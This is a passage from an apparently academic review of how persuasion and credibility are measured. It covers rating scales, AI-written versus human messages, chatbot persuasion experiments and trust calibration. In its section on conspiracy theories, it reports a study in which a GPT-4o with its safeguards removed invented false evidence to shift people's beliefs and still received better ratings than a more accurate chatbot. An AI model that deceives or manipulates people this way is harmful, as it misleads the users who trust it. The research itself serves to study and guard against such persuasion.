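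The two correlations do constrain each other somewhat. If messages account for a share *s* of the variation in both scores, and the messages' average scores have a correlation of −1, the correlation across people can be no higher than 1 − 2*s*. In O'Keefe's example *s* is about 0.02, so the limit is 0.96. A correlation of 0.41 across people would rule out a correlation of −1 between the averages only if messages accounted for more than about 30% of the variation, and competing drafts of the same leaflet are unlikely to differ that much.

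O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, calls the mistake the atomistic fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about groups from correlations across individuals. Some readers had mistaken it for Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation across everyone in a study changes or reverses within subgroups. O'Keefe's example uses the same twelve people throughout, first comparing individuals and then comparing the averages for each message.

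O'Keefe had made this mistake himself in the 2018 review. His later examples include a 2024 study by Simchon and colleagues, who used ratings of persuasiveness to assess political messages and justified this by citing a meta-analysis of correlations across people. He also describes a case where the two kinds of analysis gave different results. People who felt more shame had stronger intentions to give to charity, but appeals that aroused more shame did not produce stronger intentions.

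O'Keefe suspects that people's ratings predict their behaviour because the ratings partly measure readiness to change. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advert convincing, while a committed smoker may think it is stupid. If the first smoker quits and the second does not, their ratings will predict quitting even if the advert had no effect on either of them. In studies he cites, people who had been vaccinated against HPV rated messages about the vaccine more favourably than people who had not, and smokers who had tried to quit before gave anti-smoking adverts higher ratings.

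Several researchers defended PME. In reply to the 2018 review, Joseph Cappella argued that PME is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Davis and Duke argued that the success of real health campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. Those successes show that planners who use ratings can produce a good campaign, but not that the drafts they rejected would have done worse. Noar and his co-authors took the correlations in their tobacco review as a sign that PME has some predictive value, which is the inference O'Keefe rejects.

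### Whether ratings come before persuasion

Defenders of PME have also tried to show that a favourable rating leads to persuasion and is not just a result of it. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) reports five studies, with 119 to 237 people each, and the results of all five supported the view that ratings come first. However, two of the studies fitted statistical models to ratings and attitudes from a single survey, and such data are weak evidence of which came first.

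Evidence from repeated surveys is more mixed. Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs*, used five waves of data on 1,128 participants in the evaluation of a national youth tobacco campaign. Higher ratings predicted beliefs closer to the campaign's message in a later wave, but those beliefs also predicted higher ratings later. O'Keefe's explanation would predict the second result, since people who already agree with a campaign should think better of its adverts.

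The best evidence in PME's favour comes from a randomised trial. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either adverts from The Real Cost, a campaign against youth vaping, or control videos. They showed participants three videos at each of the first three visits and measured susceptibility to vaping at all four. The adverts received higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and participants who watched them were less susceptible at the end. Ratings at the first visit also predicted each participant's susceptibility at every visit.

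This trial does compare messages, and the videos that worked received higher ratings. But it makes only one comparison, between a professional campaign and control videos. Planners usually have to choose among several competent adverts, where the differences are smaller and a ranking based on ratings is more likely to be wrong.

The wording of the PME questions may matter too. Ma and colleagues asked about both "message perceptions" (whether an advert is likely to hold people's attention and make them think) and "effects perceptions" (whether it is likely to change what they do). Effects perceptions statistically accounted for the whole effect of the adverts on susceptibility, and message perceptions for only a small part of it. In research on anti-smoking messages, Baig and colleagues (2021) similarly found that message perceptions were closely related to attention and effects perceptions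 to quitting behaviour.

Effects perceptions might do better partly because they overlap with the outcome. *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use* describes a three-item version in which people rate whether a message discouraged them from smoking or vaping, made it seem unpleasant and made them worry about their health. A teenager who agrees that an advert put them off vaping is already reporting a change in attitude. Such questions may be good for selecting adverts, but their success would not show that a more general question, such as how convincing an advert is, works equally well. Noar and colleagues (2023) validated a youth version of the scale and found correlations of between −0.14 and −0.37 with favourable attitudes and susceptibility to vaping and smoking. These correlations again compare people rather than adverts, although The Real Cost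 adverts received higher ratings than the control videos.

*Targeted Versus Nontargeted Communication About Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* shows how ratings and intentions can differ when researchers compare similar messages. It tested one targeted message and two general ones on three groups of smokers. One group rated the targeted message as more persuasive, but it did not affect their intentions to quit. Another group rated it as less persuasive, and it left them with weaker intentions to quit than the general messages did. The third group showed no difference on either measure. The ratings therefore matched the effects on intentions in two groups and were apparently misleading in one. However, the rating comparison was more sensitive because each person rated all three messages, so it could have detected a difference too small to show up in intentions.

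### Policy messages from unseen authors

Readers may respond to different qualities in AI-written messages than in human-written ones, so a rating that works for human writing could fail for AI writing. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, point out that viewing a message more favourably does not necessarily change a reader's attitude. They measured support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after people read a message about it. They ran three experiments in late 2022, with 4,829 Americans in total, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current models.

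Two of the experiments also included messages written by members of the public, and AI messages that an earlier participant had picked from a set of five. The table shows how much more support each group expressed than a control group, which read about an irrelevant topic such as the history of skiing.

| Message | Public smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 3.62 | 1.81 |
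| Written by a person | 3.36 | 2.35 |
| Written by AI, picked by a person | 5.04 | 2.35 |

The AI and human messages had similar effects. The AI messages did 0.26 points better than the human messages on smoking and 0.52 points worse on guns, and neither difference was significant. In the third experiment, which covered four other policies and had no human messages, AI messages raised support by 3.15 points.

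Bai and colleagues did not tell readers who had written the messages. In the experiment on guns, 94.4% of those who read an AI message guessed that the author was human, almost the same as the 94.7% of those who read a human message. Yet compared with readers of human messages, readers of AI messages thought the author was better informed, more logical and less angry, but less distinctive and less inclined to tell stories. Their impressions of how warm, moral or authentic the author was did not differ significantly. Unlike in the label experiments, these impressions must have come from the text.

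Readers saw the AI authors as better informed and more logical than the human authors, but the AI messages were not more persuasive overall. Perhaps those qualities have little effect on attitudes to gun control, or perhaps telling fewer stories offset the benefit of the AI messages' logic. Bai and colleagues found that readers who were persuaded more by an AI message tended to see its author as factual and logical, while readers who were persuaded more by a human message tended to see its author as original. They interpret this as a sign that the AI and human messages persuaded readers in somewhat different ways.

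But these are correlations across readers, so O'Keefe's objection applies. They don't show that a more logical AI message would persuade more people. A reader who already likes a policy may be both easier to persuade and quicker to call the author logical. Walsh reports that the AI messages had their strongest effects on people who already supported the policies. According to Bai and colleagues, someone who started 50 points more favourable moved about 2.5 points further after reading an AI message, and there was no such pattern for the human messages.

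The messages that participants picked are more useful evidence, because they show what happens when people choose between AI messages. In the two experiments combined, picked messages raised support by 0.94 points more than unpicked ones (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88). That gain is about a third of the average effect of an unpicked message, and would be useful if real. Only one person made each choice, and the average judgement of a hundred raters should be less erratic. However, the result just missed statistical significance, and the gain was much smaller for guns than for smoking.

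### Ratings and donations for the same posts

Most experiments measure either ratings of persuasiveness or actual persuasion. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured both for the same posts, with real donations as the outcome. In two studies, with 658 and 642 Americans, participants saw six social media posts, each asking for donations to a different charity. GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts and people had written the other three, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Each participant could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide any part of it among the charities.

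Each post was generic, personalised or falsely personalised. The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity. A personalised post addressed the reader's own group, and a falsely personalised one addressed a very different group, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post intended for young, left-leaning, non-religious women. In the first study, the human writers were 16 students and graduates trained in behavioural science. In the second, they were 164 members of the public who wrote personalised posts for people like themselves and competed for ten-dollar prizes.

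Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale that Caffier and colleagues adapted from the persuasiveness scale in *Can I Influence You?*. The statements were that the post made them want to donate, was convincing, and gave a compelling reason to consider donating.

| | Study 1: AI | Study 1: human | Study 2: AI | Study 2: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1–7) | 5.09 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.46 |
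| Average share of the bonus given per post | 14.2% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 10.5% |

In both studies, the AI posts scored higher on perceived message effectiveness (PME), measured by ratings, and on actual message effectiveness (AME), measured by donations. The ratings overstated the advantage, though. In the first study, the AI posts led by 0.23 standard deviations on ratings but only 0.11 on donations, or about 0.15 cents per post. Participants were also giving away only ten cents of the researchers' money, so the donations are weak evidence of how people would respond to an appeal for ten dollars of their own.

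The two measures differed on personalisation. In the first study, true personalisation did not significantly improve either measure, and false personalisation lowered both. The results of the second study were less consistent.

| Type of post (Study 2) | Rating, AI posts | Rating, human posts | Share of the bonus, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4.94 | 4.40 | 11.1% |
| Personalised | 4.93 | 4.53 | 13.7% |
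| Falsely personalised | 4.55 | 4.44 | 11.0% |

Personalised posts brought in significantly more money than generic ones but did not get significantly higher ratings. A charity that tested its posts only with ratings would have concluded that personalising them was not worth the effort. Falsely personalised AI posts got clearly lower ratings than generic ones, but false personalisation made almost no difference to donations.

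One explanation is that people notice when a post is meant for someone else and rate it lower, but don't notice when a post suits them. The measures also may not really have disagreed. Personalisation raised donations by 0.12 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.21, and ratings by about 0.04, judging from the tables. A true effect of 0.06 on both would fit these figures reasonably well.

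Other research on personalisation is just as inconsistent. Caffier and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated AI messages tailored to them as more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) measured attitudes to controversial political issues and found that tailored AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Ratings would have overestimated the benefit of personalisation in that comparison, whereas they underestimated it in the second donation study. Researchers therefore can't correct for the error simply by discounting high ratings of tailored messages.

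Ratings correlated with donations at 0.34 in the first donation study and 0.38 in the second. These correlations again mix differences between people with differences between posts, so they may not support PME. In the first study, more religious participants gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.29) and larger donations (0.20), whichever post they read. People who already knew a charity also rated its post higher and donated more to it. Both patterns would produce a correlation between ratings and donations even if the wording of the posts made no difference.

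Participants rated the posts and divided the money in one sitting, with all six posts on the same page. Someone who has just given four cents to a charity may feel obliged to rate its post as convincing. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, which balances the influence of one on the other but does not remove it.

Anyone could use the data published by Caffier and colleagues to test whether higher-rated posts raised more money, by averaging the ratings for each post and then comparing the posts. But the first study used 600 different posts, so each had between six and seven readers on average. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the average for one post would typically be wrong by about 0.6 points, more than twice the overall gap between AI and human posts. Using so many posts keeps the main result from depending on a few good or bad ones, but it makes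 individual posts almost impossible to rank.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would need many AI-written and human-written messages on several topics, each read by enough people. One random sample would rate the messages. A second would state its opinion on a topic, read one message about it and state its opinion again, without seeing any rating questions. A control group would read something irrelevant. Because different people would give the ratings and the opinions, personal traits such as religiosity could not create a correlation between them, and nobody could adjust one answer to match the other.

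The researchers would compute an average rating and an average effect for each message, then compare messages within each topic. Comparing across topics could mislead them. If smoking messages got higher ratings than gun messages and also changed more minds, ratings would seem to predict persuasion even if they couldn't predict which of two smoking messages was more persuasive.

Measuring attitudes would probably be enough, without also observing behaviour. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe compared 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The rating question should also specify whose response it is about, since raters in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* differed in whom they had in mind.

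To see whether ratings mean the same thing for AI and human messages, researchers could fit

$$A_j = a + bP_j + cD_j + e_j$$

where *A* is the average effect of message *j*, *P* is its average rating, *D* is 1 for an AI message and 0 for a human one, and *e* is whatever the ratings fail to predict. If *b* is positive, messages with higher ratings persuade more people. If *c* is negative, an AI message persuades fewer people than a human message with the same rating.

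There is some reason to expect a negative *c*. Caffier and colleagues found that the AI posts used longer words, a wider vocabulary and more positive and moral language than the human ones. If readers reward polish in their ratings but not with their money, ratings will overstate how persuasive AI messages are. A researcher should also check whether *b* differs between AI and human messages, since ratings might rank human messages accurately but not AI messages. The same data could show whether a language model's scores predict persuasion better than human ratings do.

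The experiment would have to be large. The confidence intervals that Bai and colleagues reported imply that readers' final opinions had a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, after adjusting for their initial opinions. With 100 readers per message, the estimated effect of each message would have a standard error of about 1 point. If the true effects of the messages also had a standard deviation of 1 point, half of the variation in the estimates would be noise.

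Noise makes the observed correlation between messages smaller than the true one:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_P R_A}$$

Here *R* is the share of the variation in each average that reflects real differences between messages. With 400 readers per message, *R* would be 0.8 for AME. If it were also 0.8 for PME, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.4. An experiment with 40 messages and 16,000 readers would then give a confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.63, so the scale could be nearly useless or good. With 100 messages and 40,000 readers, the interval would narrow to 0.22–0.55.

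The true correlation also determines how much a campaign gains by using ratings. Under the same assumptions and with normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that choosing the top-rated of ten messages instead of a random one gains about 0.8 points of support. The 58% success rate in O'Keefe's review corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 and a gain of about 0.4 points. The AI messages tested by Bai and colleagues raised support by only 2 to 4 points, so even the smaller gain might make it worth spending an afternoon collecting ratings.

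## Credibility ratings in persuasive conversations with chatbots

Messages are easiest to compare when many people read the same text. A chatbot writes new text for each person, partly in reply to what that person types, so researchers who study these conversations need other ways to measure persuasion and people's opinion of the persuader.

### Measuring persuasion without a fixed text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) uses a typical procedure. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated the policy again. A control group used the same scales before and after chatting with ChatGPT about something non-political. The persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, after adjusting for their initial ones.

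A control group is especially important when a chatbot argues against whatever each person believes, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, which looks like persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had chatbots argue this way, and they warn that the change in their participants' opinions is not a clean estimate of persuasion. The control group's task also affects what the result means. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, ran an experiment with spoken conversations about feminism and had the control group record a short statement of their own views, to separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of thinking about the topic.

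Scales for rating a message are harder to adapt. O'Keefe's method of comparing messages by their average ratings needs many readers per message, but each conversation has only one. If one driver gives a chat about antihistamines a 7 and another gives a different chat a 4, the first chat may have been better, or the first driver may have been easier to please. The drivers also helped write what they are rating, since someone who keeps asking for evidence will probably get more of it. And a long chat may contain dozens of claims, so a driver who rates it "accurate" could be thinking of the last reply, the most memorable claim or a rough average.

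Researchers can compare persuaders, such as two chatbots with different instructions, by averaging ratings over hundreds of conversations with each. They often use a few single questions about the conversation partner instead of an established credibility scale. Single questions are quick, but researchers can't check whether they group into factors such as competence and goodwill.

### From parity to a large lead

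Experiments up to early 2025 provided little evidence that language models were more persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). About 76% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the near-zero average does not mean that models and people were equally persuasive in every experiment.

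Two of the 12 results were ratings of perceived message effectiveness (PME), so the average mixes PME with actual persuasion. Seven of the results came from single messages and five from conversations. In an analysis that adjusted for the model and the topic, conversations favoured the language models by 0.49 standard deviations more than single messages did. Hölbling and colleagues advise caution about this figure because they estimated five such differences from only 12 results.

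Hackenburg and colleagues found a much larger advantage for AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. In three of their four experiments, the persuaders argued for British policies. Leading models from several companies, instructed to use plenty of information, raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including, for all but the first group, prizes of up to £1,000.

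| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the topics and researched them for about 8 hours | 8.3 |
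| 43 of these debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. Its 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

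Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Differences in method probably explain part of the change since the meta-analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models and studied only conversations. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people in which conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. The comparisons in the meta-analysis also included many short texts of similar length, so a language model could gain little from its speed.

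### Speed, quantity and the partner's image

Speed seems to have mattered a great deal. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a slower AI that waited about 92 seconds before sending replies of about 55 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters then disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

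The restrictions also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the unrestricted AI had no significant advantage over people.

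This is strong evidence that speed and length together gave the AI its lead, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the fast or slow version. The evidence about the number of claims is weaker, because the researchers didn't vary it separately. Coaching increased the number of claims debaters made per conversation by 54%, or about 1.6, which implies a rise from roughly three to fewer than five. The slow AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so something other than the number of claims must explain some of the debaters' persuasiveness.

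Perceived credibility could still have contributed to persuasion. A participant who receives 37 facts may weigh each one, or may conclude that anyone who knows so much is probably right. In the second case, perceived competence accounts for much of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may similarly treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and they cannot rule this out with their data.

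Participants answered seven questions about their partner rather than completing a full credibility scale. The slow AI scored about 12 points out of 100 lower than the fast one on the strength of its arguments and on how much participants felt they had learned. It also scored 6.8 points lower on how well they felt understood, which is close to goodwill, and 6.4 points lower on enjoyment. But it scored 7.5 points higher on seeming human, so that quality can't explain why the fast version persuaded more people.

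Such ratings are hard to interpret, as the donation experiment shows. Participants answered 14 questions about seven persuasion techniques, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on every one. The AI was instructed to use only one technique, explaining what a donation achieves. It led by 10.3 points on that technique, but its largest lead, 15 points, was on helping people plan how they would act. It may have used other techniques without being instructed to. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the uniformly high scores may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced", in which case the ratings are partly a result of persuasion.

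### Higher ratings for a less accurate chatbot

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared ratings of chatbots that argued for and against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part, so their belief had room to rise or fall.

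In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards could invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, so it was about equally persuasive in both directions. An automated system checked its factual claims.

| Measure | Chatbot arguing for the theory | Chatbot arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave new information (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
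| Strength of arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Biased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rise in trust in AI (seven-point scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Share of supporting claims that were false | 26.5% | 11.8% |

Participants gave better ratings to the chatbot that made more than twice as many false claims, and they considered it no more biased than the other. A company that used these ratings to choose between the two would have picked the one that misled people. About 91% of the theories were also false, according to the same kind of automated check.

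Participants may still have answered the questions correctly. The chatbot that made things up provided more new information, since nobody could have heard its invented facts before. It was probably also more collaborative, because it agreed with participants, who had chosen theories they found partly plausible. The ratings describe people's experience reasonably well, and are misleading only if a researcher treats novelty or agreement as a sign of quality.

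Costello and colleagues found similar differences in the first three ratings when they repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o. The evidence on trust is weaker, because trust ratings for the two chatbots differed by only 0.09 standard deviations in each experiment, and the difference was not statistically significant in the second. In one sentence, the researchers report that pooled ratings from all four experiments favoured the chatbot that argued *against* the theories. This contradicts their abstract and the results above, and is probably a slip.

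False claims do little to lower a chatbot's ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely linked as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. This doesn't mean that people always prefer inaccurate chatbots. Costello and colleagues had told their chatbot that it could lie, and among ordinary chatbots the more accurate ones might also explain things better.

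Persuasiveness is also a poor sign of quality, since the two chatbots in the first experiment changed beliefs about equally. In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. The chatbot arguing for the theories still raised belief, though by 4.6 points compared with 11.9 in the second experiment, and only 5.9% of its claims were false. A chatbot can mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, so judging its quality requires checking its conclusion as well as its individual claims.

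Costello and colleagues collected the ratings before telling participants that the chatbot might have used false information. A second chatbot then corrected the false claims, and in the first experiment belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Asking participants to rate the original chatbot again after the correction would show how much their good opinion of it depended on not knowing that it had made false claims.

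### Conversational style and verification

People may also rate a chatbot highly because of its style. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received a false answer in a more or less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants trusted the more conversational version more. Because each participant sent only one prompt, the experiment tested the effect of a conversational writing style, not of a long exchange.

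Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the answer. Some participants had no way to check, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, and others could click it if they wished. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and that nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

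The compulsory button provides the better evidence that checking lowers trust. People who choose to check an answer may already be suspicious of it, so comparing them with people who did not check cannot separate the effect of checking from that earlier suspicion. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) supports this concern, finding that when people could use both a chatbot and web search, their decision to check depended mainly on their existing views, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

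It is less clear whether a pleasant style also changes minds. *The Decision to Verify* found that a warm style made people more likely to agree with a chatbot when it was wrong. In the spoken conversations about feminism, however, Frantzi and colleagues found that flattering and agreeable behaviour affected how people experienced the conversation but was not linked to changes in opinion. Almost every conversation contained such behaviour, though, so there were few without it to compare. The researchers also randomly assigned the position the chatbot defended, but not this behaviour.

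### Why later ratings cannot identify the cause

If participants who rated a chatbot as more credible also changed their minds more, its perceived credibility may have persuaded them. They may instead have found the arguments convincing and concluded that the chatbot knew its subject, or they may be agreeable people who give high ratings and change their minds easily. Ratings collected after the conversation are consistent with all three explanations.

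Randomly assigning people to an AI or a human persuader can show that the AI caused more attitude change, and perhaps higher credibility ratings, but not that the ratings explain the attitude change. Researchers often try to show this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case credibility. However, the analysis can indicate that credibility plays a role when it doesn't.

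Imagine that AI persuades people *c* points more than a human does, and that credibility has no influence on anyone. People simply give higher ratings to a partner who has convinced them:

$$Y = cT + e, \qquad M = kY + u$$

Here *T* is 1 for an AI persuader and 0 for a human, *Y* is final agreement and *M* is the credibility rating. The number *k* is how far the rating rises with each point of agreement, while *e* and *u* are unrelated individual differences. A standard mediation analysis multiplies the AI's effect on the rating by the relationship between rating and agreement among people with the same kind of persuader. In this example, the result is

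$$kc \times \frac{k\sigma_e^2}{k^2\sigma_e^2+\sigma_u^2} = c\rho^2$$

where σ² is the variance of each kind of individual difference and ρ is the correlation between rating and agreement among people with the same kind of persuader. If the AI's lead is 6 points and ρ is 0.5, the analysis will attribute 1.5 points, a quarter of the lead, to credibility. The true figure is zero. A larger sample would only make the wrong answer more precise.

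Liao and Sundar's explanation of their results has a similar weakness. They conclude that a conversational style raises trust by weakening the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human judgement and feeling. In an earlier conference abstract with the same design and number of participants, they instead emphasised a heuristic based on social presence, the sense of dealing with a social being. Both may contribute, but the experiment varied only the style, so it provides much better evidence that style affects trust than of how it does so.

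When trust is measured before the conversation, persuasion can't have caused it. Across their four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who already trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. For each standard deviation of trust, the gap between the beliefs produced by the two chatbots grew by 5.4 points. Prior trust may still be correlated with other traits that affect how easily people are persuaded. Frequent users of AI, for example, were harder to persuade.

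### Changing credibility before the conversation

Researchers can test whether credibility affects persuasion by randomly changing what people think of a chatbot before they talk to it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Before ChatGPT tried to change each person's mind in three rounds of conversation, some participants read that its training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also linked the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to that party.

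On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest message. That message reduced persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). A general warning that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect. ChatGPT had the same instructions throughout, so this is good evidence that what people believe about a chatbot can change how much it persuades them.

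The message also lowered ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and general trust in AI by 0.10. After the conversation, people who had seen the strongest message agreed with the mistaken belief 0.22 standard deviations more than people who had seen none. The fall in trust is too small to explain this difference. If the message had worked only by reducing trust, a difference of one standard deviation in trust would have to change opinions by about 2.2 standard deviations, but the entire conversation changed them by only 0.84 in the group that saw no message. The message must also have worked in some other way, perhaps by making people think of ChatGPT as a political opponent.

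People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more. Their arguments probably drew different replies from ChatGPT, so the two groups may not have read the same arguments from it. The experiment measures the total effect of the message, but can't show how much of it came from people discounting the same arguments and how much from their having a different conversation.

Orchinik and Rand also intervened before the conversation, in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a warning that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced attitude change by 48% but did not significantly lower general trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100. Measuring only trust would therefore have missed the warning's effect. By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues' banners about flattery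 lowered trust but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence.

Orchinik and Rand take the small change in trust as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without making them suspicious of AI in general. That is plausible, because they asked about generative AI as a whole, and someone can distrust one chatbot's arguments about housing and still trust AI to summarise a document. Asking about the chatbot in the conversation would have better tested whether the warning worked by reducing the chatbot's credibility.

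None of these experiments varied the parts of source credibility separately. A researcher could do so with the pharmacy chain's chatbot by giving drivers different information before they ask about hay fever. To vary perceived competence, some would learn that the chatbot did well on a pharmacy exam and others that it did badly. To vary perceived goodwill, some would learn that the chain profits from its recommendations and others that it does not. Every driver would talk to a chatbot with the same instructions, but a random half would first rate its credibility. Their ratings would show whether the information had changed perceived competence or goodwill, and comparing the two halves would show whether rating the chatbot affected persuasion.

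To keep the text constant as well, the researcher could save some of the conversations and show each one to a hundred new people, giving them different descriptions of the chatbot. Each conversation would then have an average rating and an average effect, as in O'Keefe's comparisons of messages. But the new readers could not argue back, so the researcher would need both versions of the experiment.

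## Reliance experiments and the measurement of trust calibration

A trust score measures only what a person thinks of a source, so nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low without knowing how often the source is right. If the driver with hay fever rates the chatbot 6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, that score is sensible when the chatbot is nearly always right about medicines, but too high when it is right half the time.

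The idea of trust calibration comes from research on automated machinery. In a 2004 article, the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See argued that people will misuse a system if they trust it too much and won't use a good one if they trust it too little. They also wanted trust to have good resolution, meaning that large differences in systems' ability should produce large differences in trust.

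*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains Lee and See's account, in which beliefs about a system lead to an attitude of trust, then to an intention and finally to behaviour. Any of these steps can fail to follow from the one before. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought AI was bad at mathematics but relied on it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

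### Two groups with the same trust score

Suppose one chatbot is right 90% of the time and another is right 10% of the time. Two groups of people each receive 100 answers from each chatbot, so each group sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Nobody can tell which answers are right, and the more people trust a chatbot, the more often they follow its answers.

| Hypothetical results | Group A | Group B |
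|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the accurate chatbot (1–7) | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Average trust in the inaccurate chatbot (1–7) | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Average trust overall | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Answers followed, out of 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 100 | 18 | 50 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 100 | 18 | 50 |

A researcher who knew only the average trust score, or only how many answers people followed, would think the groups were identical. One way to measure the difference is

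$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|f_k-a_k|$$

where *K* is the number of sources, *f* is the share of a source's answers that people follow and *a* is the share that are right. Group A follows 90% of the accurate chatbot's answers and 10% of the other's, so its error is zero. Group B follows half of each, so its error is 0.4.

Even with zero error, Group A could make better decisions. If it always followed the accurate chatbot and never followed the other, it would follow 10 wrong answers and reject 10 right ones, instead of 18 of each. Matching reliance to accuracy is therefore a reasonable standard for judging whether people notice how good a source is, but a poor rule for deciding whether to follow its advice.

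The formula also requires trust and accuracy to be in the same units, but the trust checklist doesn't specify how accurate a system should be to deserve a 6. With a questionnaire, researchers can test whether scores rise and fall with accuracy, or ask people to estimate how often the source is right and compare the estimate with the actual rate.

### Measuring reliance

Most reliance experiments use a procedure that psychologists developed for human advisers. The participant answers a question, receives advice and answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the judge-advisor framework, with the participant as the judge. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

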